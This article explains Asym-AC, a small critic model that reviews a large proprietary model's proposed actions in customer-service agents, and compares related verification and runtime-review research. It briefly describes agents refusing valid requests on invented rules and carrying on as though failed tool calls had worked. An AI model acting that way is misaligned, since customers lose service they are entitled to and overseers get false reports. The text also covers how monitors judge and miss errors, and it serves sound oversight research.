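# Small Critics for Large Actors: Runtime Supervision of Proprietary Models in Conversational Agents

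## What the small critic does and where the idea comes from

A customer-service agent that runs on a large language model chats with a customer and, between messages, calls software that looks up orders, changes bookings or issues refunds. The most capable models for this work are often proprietary. A company that builds on one exchanges text with it through an interface (an API) and cannot retrain it when the agent misreads a refund rule. A runtime critic is a second, much smaller model that corrects the large one from outside. It reads what the large model is about to do and sends back a comment before the software carries out the action. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at AWS Agentic AI, part of Amazon's cloud business, developed one version, Asym-AC, and posted it on 31 March 2026 in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*.

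An example in the paper's appendix shows how the critic works. A customer with a round trip from Las Vegas to Houston, with a stop in Phoenix on the way out, asks to change to a nonstop flight. The airline's agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, finds the flight and two payment methods in the customer's account, a travel certificate and a gift card. It proposes to update the reservation using the certificate. Before the booking is changed, the proposal goes to the critic, an open Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for the job. By their summary, the critic responds that a certificate's balance is non-refundable and that the refund must go to the original payment method. Claude then switches to the gift card, the system books the nonstop flight, and the customer gets $61 back. Without the critic, the same model tried to use the certificate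 and failed the task.

The critic reached the right verdict for a slightly wrong reason. This task comes from the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), whose airline rules require customers changing flights to provide a gift card or credit card for payment or refund. The line about original payment methods applies to cancellations. The error didn't affect the verdict because both readings rule out the certificate, but one correct verdict is weak evidence that the critic applies the rules correctly.

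The large, fixed model is the **actor** and the small one is the **critic**. At each turn, the actor either writes to the user or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to a piece of software, such as "get the details of this reservation". Some tool calls only read records, while state-changing calls, such as rebooking the flight, alter them. The domain policy is the written set of business rules that the agent must follow, and it is in the actor's instructions from the start of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues write the full record of a conversation, its trajectory, as τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T), where each o is what the agent observes (the user's message or a tool's output) and each a is what the agent does. An episode is one run of one benchmark task, and it yields one trajectory and one score R(τ) between 0 and 1. A review is one call of the critic on one proposed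 action, and an intervention is a review that rejects the proposal or asks for a change.

The timing matters because the agent gets one attempt. Jiang and colleagues call this the "one-shot" setting (elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means giving a model one worked example). Yao and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop's policy allows one exchange per order, so the agent should collect both items first. Instead, the agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanges one item straight away with the customer's consent, and the other can no longer be exchanged. A comment that arrives after that call, or after a wrong cancellation, is useless because the action can't be undone.

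### Two meanings of "actor–critic"

The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and there both halves belong to a training procedure. The actor is the part that chooses actions. The critic is a value function V(s), an estimate of how much reward is still to come from situation s. After each action the training code computes

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.6 before the action and 0.3 after it, with no reward in between and no discounting. Then δ is −0.3. Things went worse than the critic had predicted, and, on that evidence alone, the code adjusts the actor's weights so that the action becomes less likely.

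Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, computes an "advantage" for each action by summing the δ's of successive steps with decaying weights. It also limits how much any one update can gain from changing the actor. The critic learns too, by reducing the squared gap between its estimates and the rewards that followed. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

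Asym-AC keeps very little of this beyond the division of labour, in which one model proposes and another evaluates. Its critic writes comments in ordinary language and does not estimate value. Each comment is added to the conversation as text, and the actor responds with a revised action. The actor's weights do not change, so it learns nothing from one customer that it can use with the next. Jiang and colleagues do state a training goal that looks like reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected score R(τ), but only over the critic's parameters. In practice, they fine-tune the critic on example comments and do not optimise the score directly.

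"Asymmetric actor–critic" has a second use. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO; Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reinforcement-learning meaning but makes the critic smaller than the actor. In standard PPO the two are the same size, which takes a lot of memory and compute when the actor is a language model. Liu and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter actor, though less well than a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic helped little at first, because two copies of the same pre-trained model gave nearly the same estimates. So they trained each critic on a different share of the responses to every question. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics then guided a 14-billion-parameter actor well enough to beat standard PPO, with about 20% less peak memory.

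This result applies to training a model whose weights one holds, so a company that rents its actor cannot use it. It also doesn't show that a small model can write a useful objection, since estimating a value is a different task from explaining what is wrong with a refund. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on continuous control that used the opposite arrangement, a small actor and a large critic. The quickest way to distinguish the two kinds of critic is to check whether the critic's output changes the actor's weights.

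### What the earlier methods required

Researchers have used language models to criticise other language models for some years. Two earlier designs come close to what a company with a rented actor needs, but each requires something the company does not have.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) leaves the actor's weights unchanged. After each attempt at a task, an evaluator scores the result, and a third model turns the score and the trajectory into a written lesson ("I should have taken the other action at this step"). The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three of them, the environment resets, and the actor tries the same task again with the lessons in view. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 130 of 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, over 12 consecutive trials. This method would work with an actor reached only through an API.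 But the gains come from the retries, and an airline cannot reset a customer's booking and try again. The question-answering experiments also relied on feedback after every attempt about whether the answer was correct, which is not available in the middle of a real conversation. Yao and colleagues left self-reflection out of their own tests on these grounds, writing that real agents "only have one chance to serve the user". Three of the four (Yao, Shinn and Narasimhan) had also worked on *Reflexion*.

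In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) instead train the actor and critic together. The actor answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor answers again, for a fixed number of rounds. To make training data, they steer some responses towards the right answer and others away from it by putting a correct or wrong target answer in the prompt. They then simulate one further round several times to estimate how much each steered response changed the chance of a correct final answer. Where the change is large enough, the better and worse responses form a training pair. Preference optimisation (training that makes the better of two responses more likely) then updates the critic first and the actor second. Training each once was enough in practice. The method needs access to the actor's weights, which rules out a proprietary model. Its benchmarks also differ from customer service.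 They consist of reading comprehension, science and reasoning questions, with no user to consult and no records to damage, so a bad answer in the first round does no harm if the second round corrects it.

Asym-AC combines the fixed actor from the first line of work with the trainable critic from the second, and moves the critic's comments to before execution. This is only partly new, because other systems already monitored agents while they ran. Jiang and colleagues name several, including Task Shield, which checks whether an agent's actions still serve the user's goals after someone has planted hostile instructions in its input, and ShieldAgent, which enforces safety rules. They distinguish their own work by its aim, which is to handle ordinary customer requests correctly, including refunds, baggage and hotel preferences.

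### The two test beds

Jiang and colleagues test the design on two benchmarks, and the differences between them affect how one should read any result for a critic.

*τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues built at the company Sierra, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer from a hidden instruction, which fixes the customer's identity, wishes and preferences tightly enough that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. The agent has at most 30 actions. Its reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database is identical to the annotated one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever saves more money if both are not possible, and asks what each would save. The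 agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its replies. (Jiang and colleagues describe the score by the database check alone.)

This scoring is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues concede that a perfect score does not guarantee good conduct. An agent that issues the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy and still scores 1. A critic that catches the missing confirmation therefore gets no credit, though a real shop would want it caught.

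The software blocks some mistakes but leaves others for a critic to catch. It returns an error if the agent uses a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules, including those on which tickets a customer may cancel, exist only in the policy text, and the tool does whatever the agent asks even if it breaks them. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on retail, where common sense covers most of the rules. They also sorted 36 failed retail conversations by cause. About 55% came from a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information to the customer, 25% from a wrong decision about what to do, and 19% from finishing only part of a compound request. These partly finished requests are hard for a critic that reads proposed actions to catch, because the fault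 lies in an action that the actor never proposed.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. GPT-4o solved over 60% of retail tasks in a single run, but under 25% in all of eight runs. Jiang and colleagues report the simpler average success rate over five runs per task.

Much recent work uses τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), only the agent can access the database in τ-bench, while τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the user also has tools. For example, a support agent might talk a customer through settings on the customer's own phone. *EAU* (2026), which runs the retail, airline and telecom domains, still counts a task as solved only if the final state is right and the user has received all the required information.

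*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the second test bed, has no rulebook. The agent plans a trip for a simulated user who starts with a vague request and never states preferences outright, so the agent must draw them out. For example, a user who wants a direct flight talks about a tightly packed schedule. If the agent asks a specific question, the user gives a hint like this. If it asks a general one ("any preferences for the car?"), the user asks it to be more specific. After three turns without a useful question, the user volunteers a hint at random. The possible travel aspects are flight, hotel, apartment, rental car and restaurant. For each one the trip needs, the database holds 18 options: one is best (it meets every preference at the lowest total cost), two are correct but more expensive, ten violate at least one preference, and five are noise, such as a flight lasting a thousand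 hours.

Jiang and colleagues use the single-choice version, in which the agent recommends one option per aspect of a trip. The best option scores 1, a correct but more expensive one scores 0.8, and any other scores 0. The trip's score is the average over its aspects. A critic therefore gains far more by stopping a wrong recommendation, where a correct option would add at least 0.8 to the aspect's score, than by finding a cheaper correct one, which adds at most 0.2. The three environments, T-22, T-33 and T-44, each involve two aspects. They have two, three and four implicit preferences per aspect and contain 101, 87 and 67 test tasks, respectively.

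Scores on this benchmark look low, but a random pick among the 18 options would average only (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 18, or about 0.14. In the single-choice tests that Qian and colleagues ran across all difficulty levels, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.159, barely better than chance. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Jiang and colleagues later used as their actor, scored 0.307, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.329.

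## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Asym-AC depends on the idea that a model can recognise a bad action without being able to find the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this a generation–verification asymmetry. Producing good answers typically takes a large model, they write, while smaller ones can often detect the errors. Set out in steps, the argument for a small critic is:

1. Judging a proposed action takes less capability than finding the right action.
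2. A model much smaller than the actor can therefore judge the actor's proposals reliably.
3. The actor can repair a bad proposal once it has read a sound objection.
4. So a small critic beside a large actor raises the share of tasks that succeed.

The step from line 1 to line 2 is the weak one because it goes from comparing two jobs to comparing two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large actor finds the right action 80% of the time and would judge a proposed action correctly 90% of the time, while a small model finds the right action 30% of the time and judges correctly 60% of the time. Checking is easier than producing for both models, but the small model still judges less reliably than the large one acts, so its objections may do more harm than good.

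### Cheaper, smaller or more accurate

Someone who says that checking is easier may mean that it takes less computation, that a smaller model can do it, or that it is more often correct. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

A critic usually writes less than the actor, but it has to read much the same material: the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposal. A critic of the actor's size would therefore save computation only on the writing. Most of the saving from an 8-billion-parameter critic comes from its size, so the claim about computation depends on the claim about size. Checking can even take most of the computation. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) discusses systems that generate many answers to a question and use verifiers to pick one. It cites earlier work in which beating a simple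 majority vote took 10 to 128 times the computation per question.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the example of a model that is more accurate on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". They note that raw accuracy overstates a verifier's ability when most of the candidates are right, so they subtract the score from always giving the more common verdict. If 90% of an actor's proposals are right, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

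A critic can also be less accurate than the actor and still carry useful information. Let q be the share of the actor's answers that are right, a the rate at which the critic accepts right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If one draws many answers and keeps only those that the critic accepts, the share of right answers among them is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

which is greater than q whenever a is greater than b. With q = 0.8, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, it comes to 0.86. A critic that is right 60% of the time has improved on an actor that is right 80% of the time.

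This works because rejecting a right answer does no harm when there are plenty of others. In a live conversation, the critic judges one proposal, and its objection goes back to the actor. Out of 100 proposals, the same critic would object to 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 32 of the 80 right ones. Nearly three-quarters of its objections would be mistaken, and the actor would have to keep its right answers despite them. Much of the research on verification measures the gain from filtering many answers, so its results do not directly apply to a critic judging a single proposal.

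### One clause or eighteen options

Whether a small model can do the checking depends on what it has to check. In the Las Vegas booking, the proposed call uses a travel certificate as payment, and one clause of the airline's policy lists the payment methods allowed for a flight change. Comparing the two is enough to decide whether the payment method is allowed. This is a local check, meaning a decision for which one can name in advance the clause, record or message that settles it.

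Sudoku is the textbook example of an answer that is easier to check than to produce. Solving a large puzzle is hard, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit and that the original clues are still there. The example only covers checking whether an answer satisfies the rules. To get full marks in UserBench, the agent has to choose the best option that satisfies them.

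Suppose the agent recommends one of the 18 flights and the user has four preferences. The critic can reject the flight for breaking a preference by checking that preference against one field of the flight's record. It can reject the flight on price only if it finds a cheaper one that meets all four preferences, and it can approve the flight only after ruling out every cheaper one. If there are nine cheaper flights, ruling them out takes between nine and 36 comparisons, depending on how soon each flight fails, and some of the preferences are only hinted at in the conversation. This search is most of the actor's job, and the Sudoku example gives no reason to expect that a smaller model can do it.

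Asym-AC's critic is given both kinds of work. Under its UserBench instructions, it judges whether the recommendation is optimal given the known preferences and whether the agent has failed to ask about an important one. It receives the full list of options to help it do this. In two examples in the paper's appendix, though, it seems to have left the search to the actor. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, it objected that a flight didn't suit the user's wishes on layovers and budget, and that an apartment fell short on "location, rating, or cost efficiency". It didn't name a better choice in either case, and Claude then found the best option itself.

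Some refusals are also easier to check than others. If the actor tells a customer that the policy forbids something, the critic can look for the rule. This is easy when the policy is short, even though confirming that a rule doesn't exist means reading all of it. If the actor says that nothing more can be done, the critic must consider every permitted alternative. In Jiang and colleagues' retail example, the actor steered a customer towards cancelling an order that was slightly over a card's limit, when swapping some items for cheaper versions would have brought it under. To find that alternative, the critic would have to check the catalogue and do some arithmetic as well as read the refusal and the policy.

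With an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B as critic, average success on τ-bench rose from 0.600 to 0.632, and the average score on UserBench rose from 0.328 to 0.380. Both gains are about 8% of the distance to a perfect score. If searches were simply beyond an 8-billion-parameter model, one might expect a much smaller gain on UserBench. A plausible reason for the similar gains is that most bad recommendations fail a local check. Only two of the 18 options meet every preference but cost too much, so a critic can do well on UserBench without establishing which option is cheapest. However, these scores are for the whole system and do not measure how often the critic's verdicts were right.

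### What the two cited papers tested

Jiang and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that smaller models can do the checking. Only one tests a small verifier on a larger generator, and its results are mixed.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, mainly study models that check their own answers. For each question a model writes 128 answers. The same model, or another one, then judges each answer once, and the experimenters drop those with low marks. For a generator f and a verifier g, Song and colleagues define

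gap(f, g) = accuracy of the answers from f that g keeps − accuracy of all answers from f

so a positive gap means that the verifier helped. They use base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes a model follow instructions.

In one experiment, Song and colleagues vary the generator and the verifier separately, using models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger. They say it shrank because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. Part of the shrinking may be arithmetic, since a generator that is already 99% accurate leaves only one percentage point to gain. These trends predict the smallest benefit when a small verifier checks a large generator. Song and colleagues say that this combination might still be cost-effective, but that a positive gap "cannot always be assured". This is weak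 support for a design built on that combination. It also suggests that a company should test its critic again whenever it moves to a stronger actor.

Their experiments on self-checking show that the results depend on more than model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) lost accuracy in six of eight verification settings. Song and colleagues make a similar claim about the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models, but their own table shows gains for both in seven of the eight settings, though most of Llama-2's gains are under one point.

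The form of the verdict made a large difference. In some settings, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". In one of these, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 gained 7.4 points and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 5.6. When medium-sized and large models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the gap was always positive. This gives some support for letting a critic reason before it gives its verdict.

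Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. If it were enough for answers to be easy to check in the textbook sense, even small models should have improved. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.

| Model size (parameters) | Puzzles solved (%) | Gain from self-checking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09 | −0.07 |
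| 72 billion | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Only the largest model gained, and its accuracy nearly tripled. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included people checking mathematics but not people checking a Sudoku. If that is right, a small model can still get a local check wrong when the kind of check is unfamiliar, as a company's own refund rules may well be. However, these are base models from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for the later Qwen3 models that Jiang and colleagues use as critics.

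*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) addresses a different problem, whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's answers. A small Qwen-1.5 model, trained on human-labelled data, answers unlabelled questions, and a larger model then trains on those answers. Across eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, common sense and other skills, the larger model outperformed the small one. The method changes the larger model's weights, and no model checks another's work at runtime.

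Zhou and colleagues use a verifier, a reward model trained to score the weak model's answers and pick out the more useful ones before the strong model trains on them. But this reward model starts from the strong model and has the same number of parameters, so the method does not test a small verifier. They also found, as a side result, that on some questions the weak model was right and the strong model was wrong, even after training on the weak model's answers. This finding is useful because a critic can help only in cases like these, where it catches something the actor missed. How often such cases arise in customer service is a separate question.

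### Evidence from facts, mathematics and agent tasks

The clearest evidence that a model can check an answer better than it can produce one comes from factual recall. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained models from four open families on ten paraphrases of each, testing them during training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the fact while they could still confirm it.

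This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' result on trivia questions, where self-checking changed the accuracy of every Qwen-2 model by less than one point. Davidson and colleagues' account helps reconcile the two. A model with very little exposure to a fact can neither state nor confirm it, and a model with plenty can do both, so checking is easier only in between. The studies also used different kinds of wrong answers. Song and colleagues' verifiers judged errors that a model had actually made, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong candidates themselves. As Davidson and colleagues remark, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". The errors a critic sees from a capable actor will mostly be plausible ones, like "London".

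Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on changed versions of some facts. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A critic fine-tuned on last year's refund rules and then on this year's might likewise accept refunds that only the old rules allowed. Giving the critic the current policy at every review should reduce this risk, since it can then check against the text. If the rules change often, training examples in which the critic rejects an action that only the old rule allowed would also make sense.

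The strongest result for small verifiers comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues. They had Llama 3.3 70B write many answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, then chose among the answers using 33 verifiers, which were reward models and language models prompted as judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The best and worst verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a right answer. Poor verifiers make a plain average of the scores less accurate. Weighting the verifiers by quality, with full access to the right answers, gained up to 11.2 points over the plain average.

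Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights with very few labelled answers, using how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that two verifiers make their mistakes independently. Let π be the share of answers that are right, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the rates at which verifier i accepts right and wrong answers. It follows from the assumption that

P(i and j both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

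If half the answers are right and each of two verifiers accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, both will accept the same answer 40% of the time, compared with 36% by chance. The extra four points show that the verifiers are tracking something in common, and the method relies on the assumption that this is correctness. With three or more verifiers that are better than chance, the quality of each can be calculated from the pairwise figures. Weaver uses labels for 1% of the data to estimate π, discards the weakest verifiers and fits the rest.

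When Weaver chose among its answers, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 87.7%, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. So a verifier less than one-hundredth the size of the generator can be useful, provided it has been trained on scores from larger models.

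The small verifier would be hard to use as a critic for two reasons. It outputs only a score, which doesn't show the actor what is wrong, and it chooses among many answers, while a conversation offers only one. Combining verifiers is also a problem when the critics come from the same model family, because they are likely to share mistakes and Weaver would then treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their two near-identical value functions.

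Evidence from agent tasks is less favourable. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks, some of them from τ²-bench. For each task, the models received the instructions and environment and were asked to write a program that would pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The programs were then run on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Those written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted 67.4% and rejected 94.6%.

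Yin and colleagues point out that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier has to recognise all of them. Their results by task type fit this. The models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average when they only had to check which functions an agent had called and with what arguments. They accepted 40.2% for changes to software code, and 27.7% when they had to judge an agent's interactions or the state it left the environment in, where an agent can often reach a valid result in several ways.

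Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task from τ²-bench, a customer wants to close a credit card, and the agent may look up past disputes on the account. GPT-6 Astra's program left this harmless lookup off its list of permitted tools, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own tests had not caught the mistake because its sample solution didn't include the lookup.

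A critic's job is easier in one respect, because it sees the actual proposal and the conversation behind it, while these programs had to account for every solution in advance. Most of the 19 models are also far larger than any critic discussed here, so the percentages don't predict how a small critic would do. They do show that rejecting too much is the error to watch for. A verifier that objects to nearly everything will catch nearly every bad action, so it would score very well on a test made up only of bad actions.

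### Sorting one's own decisions

Someone who is designing a critic can sort the agent's decisions before choosing a model. The method follows from the cases above.

1. Write each decision as a yes-or-no question about one proposed action, such as "Does the policy allow this payment method for a flight change?"
2. Write down what evidence would prove the action wrong and, separately, what would prove it right.
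3. If both answers name particular clauses, records or messages, the decision is a local check. If either one needs words like "every" or "no other", it is a search.

The table applies this to some decisions from the two benchmarks.

| Decision under review | What would prove it wrong | What would prove it right | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment method for a flight change | The payment clause and the method in the call | The same | Local check |
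| The customer has agreed to this change | The customer's recent messages | The same | Local check |
| The recommended flight meets a stated preference | The preference and the flight's record | The same | Local check |
| The recommended flight is the cheapest suitable one | One cheaper flight that meets every preference | Every cheaper flight, each shown to break a preference | Search |
| The policy forbids the request | The full policy, with no such rule in it | The rule and the record it applies to | Local check if the policy is short |
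| Nothing else can be done for the customer | One permitted alternative | Every alternative, each ruled out | Search |

A small critic is well suited to local checks, though some of these don't need a model at all. Ordinary code can enforce a rule that refers only to fields in a record, such as the type of a payment method. The banking example shows that such code also needs to be tested on unusual but valid actions.

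A search can often be split into a database query and a series of local checks. For example, a query can list the flights that are cheaper than the recommended one, so the critic only has to judge whether each one suits the user. When no query can produce the list, as with a refusal that may have overlooked another way to help, the designer should assume that the critic needs to be nearly as capable as the actor until a test shows otherwise. A few dozen past proposals are enough for a first test, as long as they include both valid and bad actions and someone counts how many of the valid ones the critic accepts.

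## Which turns the critic should review

A critic that is good at local checks is useful only if the system calls it at the right moments. The trigger is the rule that determines when the system calls the critic. The table lists five possible triggers, the overhead each one adds, and the errors each one can miss.

| Trigger | Cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | A review of every message and look-up | Only those that the critic fails to recognise |
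| State-changing calls | Usually a few reviews per conversation | Wrong refusals, unfinished requests, false statements to the customer |
| Final recommendations | One review per recommended item | Anything the agent does before or after recommending |
| Conversations or turns judged difficult | A classification at each customer message, plus the reviews | Errors in whatever the classifier calls easy |
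| Turns where a test has shown that review helps | An experiment over many conversations, repeated when the actor changes | Errors at turns that the test left out or that come up too rarely to measure |

Reviewing every turn increases the risk of false objections, because each review gives the critic a chance to object to something valid. Suppose a conversation has 15 correct agent turns, two of which change records, and the critic wrongly objects to 5% of valid proposals. If its mistakes are independent, the critic will raise at least one false objection in 54% of such conversations when it reviews every turn, and in 10% when it reviews only the two turns that change records.

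### Asym-AC's rule and the refusals it misses

Jiang and colleagues wrote their trigger by hand. In τ-bench, the system calls the critic when the actor proposes an action that changes records, such as booking, cancelling or modifying a flight. In UserBench, it calls the critic when the actor proposes its final recommendation for a travel aspect. In the paper's pseudocode, the trigger depends only on the proposed action, not on the conversation so far, so a list of tool names would be enough to implement it for τ-bench. The trigger also places reviews where mistakes are hardest to undo. *SABER* (2025), by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, is also built to safeguard these steps.

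The critic is supposed to catch two kinds of error, but only one reliably produces a state-changing call. In a constraint violation, the actor permits something that the policy or the user's preferences rule out. In τ-bench this usually ends in a call, which the critic reviews. In a constraint hallucination, the actor refuses something valid because it has invented or misapplied a rule. A refusal is only a message to the customer, so under the stated review rule the critic never reviews it.

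Yet in the retail example, where an order was slightly over a card's limit, the critic corrected this kind of message. The actor was about to tell the customer that it could only cancel the whole order or change the payment method, and had not proposed a state-changing call. If the critic had waited for the cancellation call, it might still have caught the mistake by reading back through the conversation, but it would have reviewed nothing if the actor had refused and then done nothing further.

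Two other details suggest that the critic reviewed more than the stated rule allows. Its τ-bench instructions include checking the action's arguments "if it contains tool calls", an odd condition if every proposal were a tool call. The second detail is the number of reviews in the training data. For UserBench, Jiang and colleagues collected exactly two per conversation, one for each travel aspect, as the rule predicts. For τ-bench retail, they collected 1,184 reviews from 171 conversations, or about seven each, and the critic approved more than five of the seven. If all of these were state changes, that is a lot for one customer. The training tasks may have needed many changes, since Jiang and colleagues kept only hard ones, but the critic may also have been reading ordinary messages. Someone who rebuilds the system from the description may therefore have the critic review fewer kinds of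 turns than it did in the system that achieved the published τ-bench gains.

Agents also fail by not acting. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes two such airline conversations. In one, the customer confirmed a new itinerary, but the agent kept discussing where the refund should go and never changed the booking. In the other, the customer wanted to remove a checked bag and switch to a nonstop flight. The agent correctly explained that it couldn't remove the bag, then stopped without making the flight change, which was allowed. A trigger based on state-changing calls would not have fired in either case.

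How often agents leave out required actions depends on the work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failures on a benchmark of business workflows by their main symptom. On average across models, 2.9% of failures were omissions of a required change to the records, and 7.0% were incomplete or contradictory handling of the request. Another 10.3% were wrong changes, which a review of state-changing calls is meant to stop. In most of the rest (79.9%), agents failed to recover from tool errors or unsuccessful look-ups, sometimes carrying on as if the call had worked. Reviewing a call before execution can't show that it will fail. In Yao and colleagues' smaller retail sample, by contrast, 19% of failures were partly finished requests, so a company should count its own failures before deciding that omissions are rare.

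*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) traces critical errors in τ²-bench conversations to the stage where they arose. Of the errors with an agreed stage, 60.7% arose in the agent's reasoning and only 6.1% in the action itself. Reviewing tool calls can still catch faulty reasoning that leads to a faulty call, but if the agent wrongly concludes that nothing can be done, there may be no call to review.

### Switching review on and off at random

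A hand-written trigger is a guess about where review helps. Checking that guess by comparing conversations that included a review with those that did not can mislead. If a system calls the critic mainly in difficult conversations, the reviewed ones will fail more often even when every review is useful. Testing one group of conversations with the critic and another without it avoids this problem, but it measures only the total effect and doesn't show which reviews produced it.

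*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises review within each conversation. Each time the actor proposes a tool call, the software freezes the proposal and gives it a 50% chance of being read by a reviewer before it goes through. The conversation then continues to its end. Because the chance of review doesn't depend on how difficult the conversation is, the only systematic difference between reviewed and unreviewed cancellation calls is the review itself. The method needs only the actor's inputs and outputs, so it works with a proprietary model.

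Sawarni and colleagues use these conversations to estimate three quantities:

- **The effect of one review, with later reviews still random.** How much does reviewing this call change the chance of final success if the coin keeps deciding about later calls?
- **The effect of one review, with no later reviews.** The same comparison, but with every later call going through unreviewed.
- **The gain from a trigger.** How much better does the agent do if it has every call of one kind reviewed, and no others, than if it has none reviewed?

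These quantities can differ a great deal. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong order and then tries to cancel it, and a reviewer would catch the mistake at either step. If the look-up isn't reviewed, the coin flip still has a 50% chance of sending the cancellation for review. Reviewing the look-up therefore raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points if later reviews stay random, and by 100 points if there are none. Reviewing both steps achieves no more than reviewing one, so adding up the effects of single reviews overstates a trigger's benefit. A company choosing a trigger needs the third quantity.

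The first is the easiest to estimate. Let A be 1 if the reviewer read the call and 0 if it did not, and let Y be 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if it failed. A statistical model, trained on other conversations, predicts the chance of success with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). With a fair coin, each call then gets the score

m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

and the average score over all cancellation calls, say, estimates the effect of reviewing one. If the model predicts 0.7 with a review and 0.6 without, a reviewed call scores 0.7 when the conversation succeeds and −1.3 when it fails. A single score means little. But if reviewed calls of this kind really do succeed 70% of the time, their scores average 0.1, the true difference. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate becomes noisier, but it does not become biased, because the probability of a review is known.

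Estimating the other two quantities requires more assumptions, because few recorded conversations follow any particular trigger from start to finish. Sawarni and colleagues model the effect of a review as a weighted sum of features, such as the tool proposed and whether an earlier call returned an error. To evaluate a trigger, they start from each conversation's actual outcome. They add the estimated effect of each review that was skipped because of the coin flip but would have happened under the trigger, and subtract the effect of each review that the trigger would have left out. The confidence intervals are valid only if the model of the effects has the right form.

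#### Results by type of call

The retail experiment used 114 original τ-bench tasks and 114 variants, each run ten times, for 2,280 conversations per actor. The actors were GPT-5 nano at minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It read the policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, and it could approve the call, replace it with another or ask the customer a question.

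Here a stronger model reviews weaker ones, the reverse of Asym-AC's arrangement. The reviewer also substitutes its own call, while Asym-AC's critic can only try to get the actor to change its call. Both differences probably make review look more useful than it would be with a small critic and a large actor.

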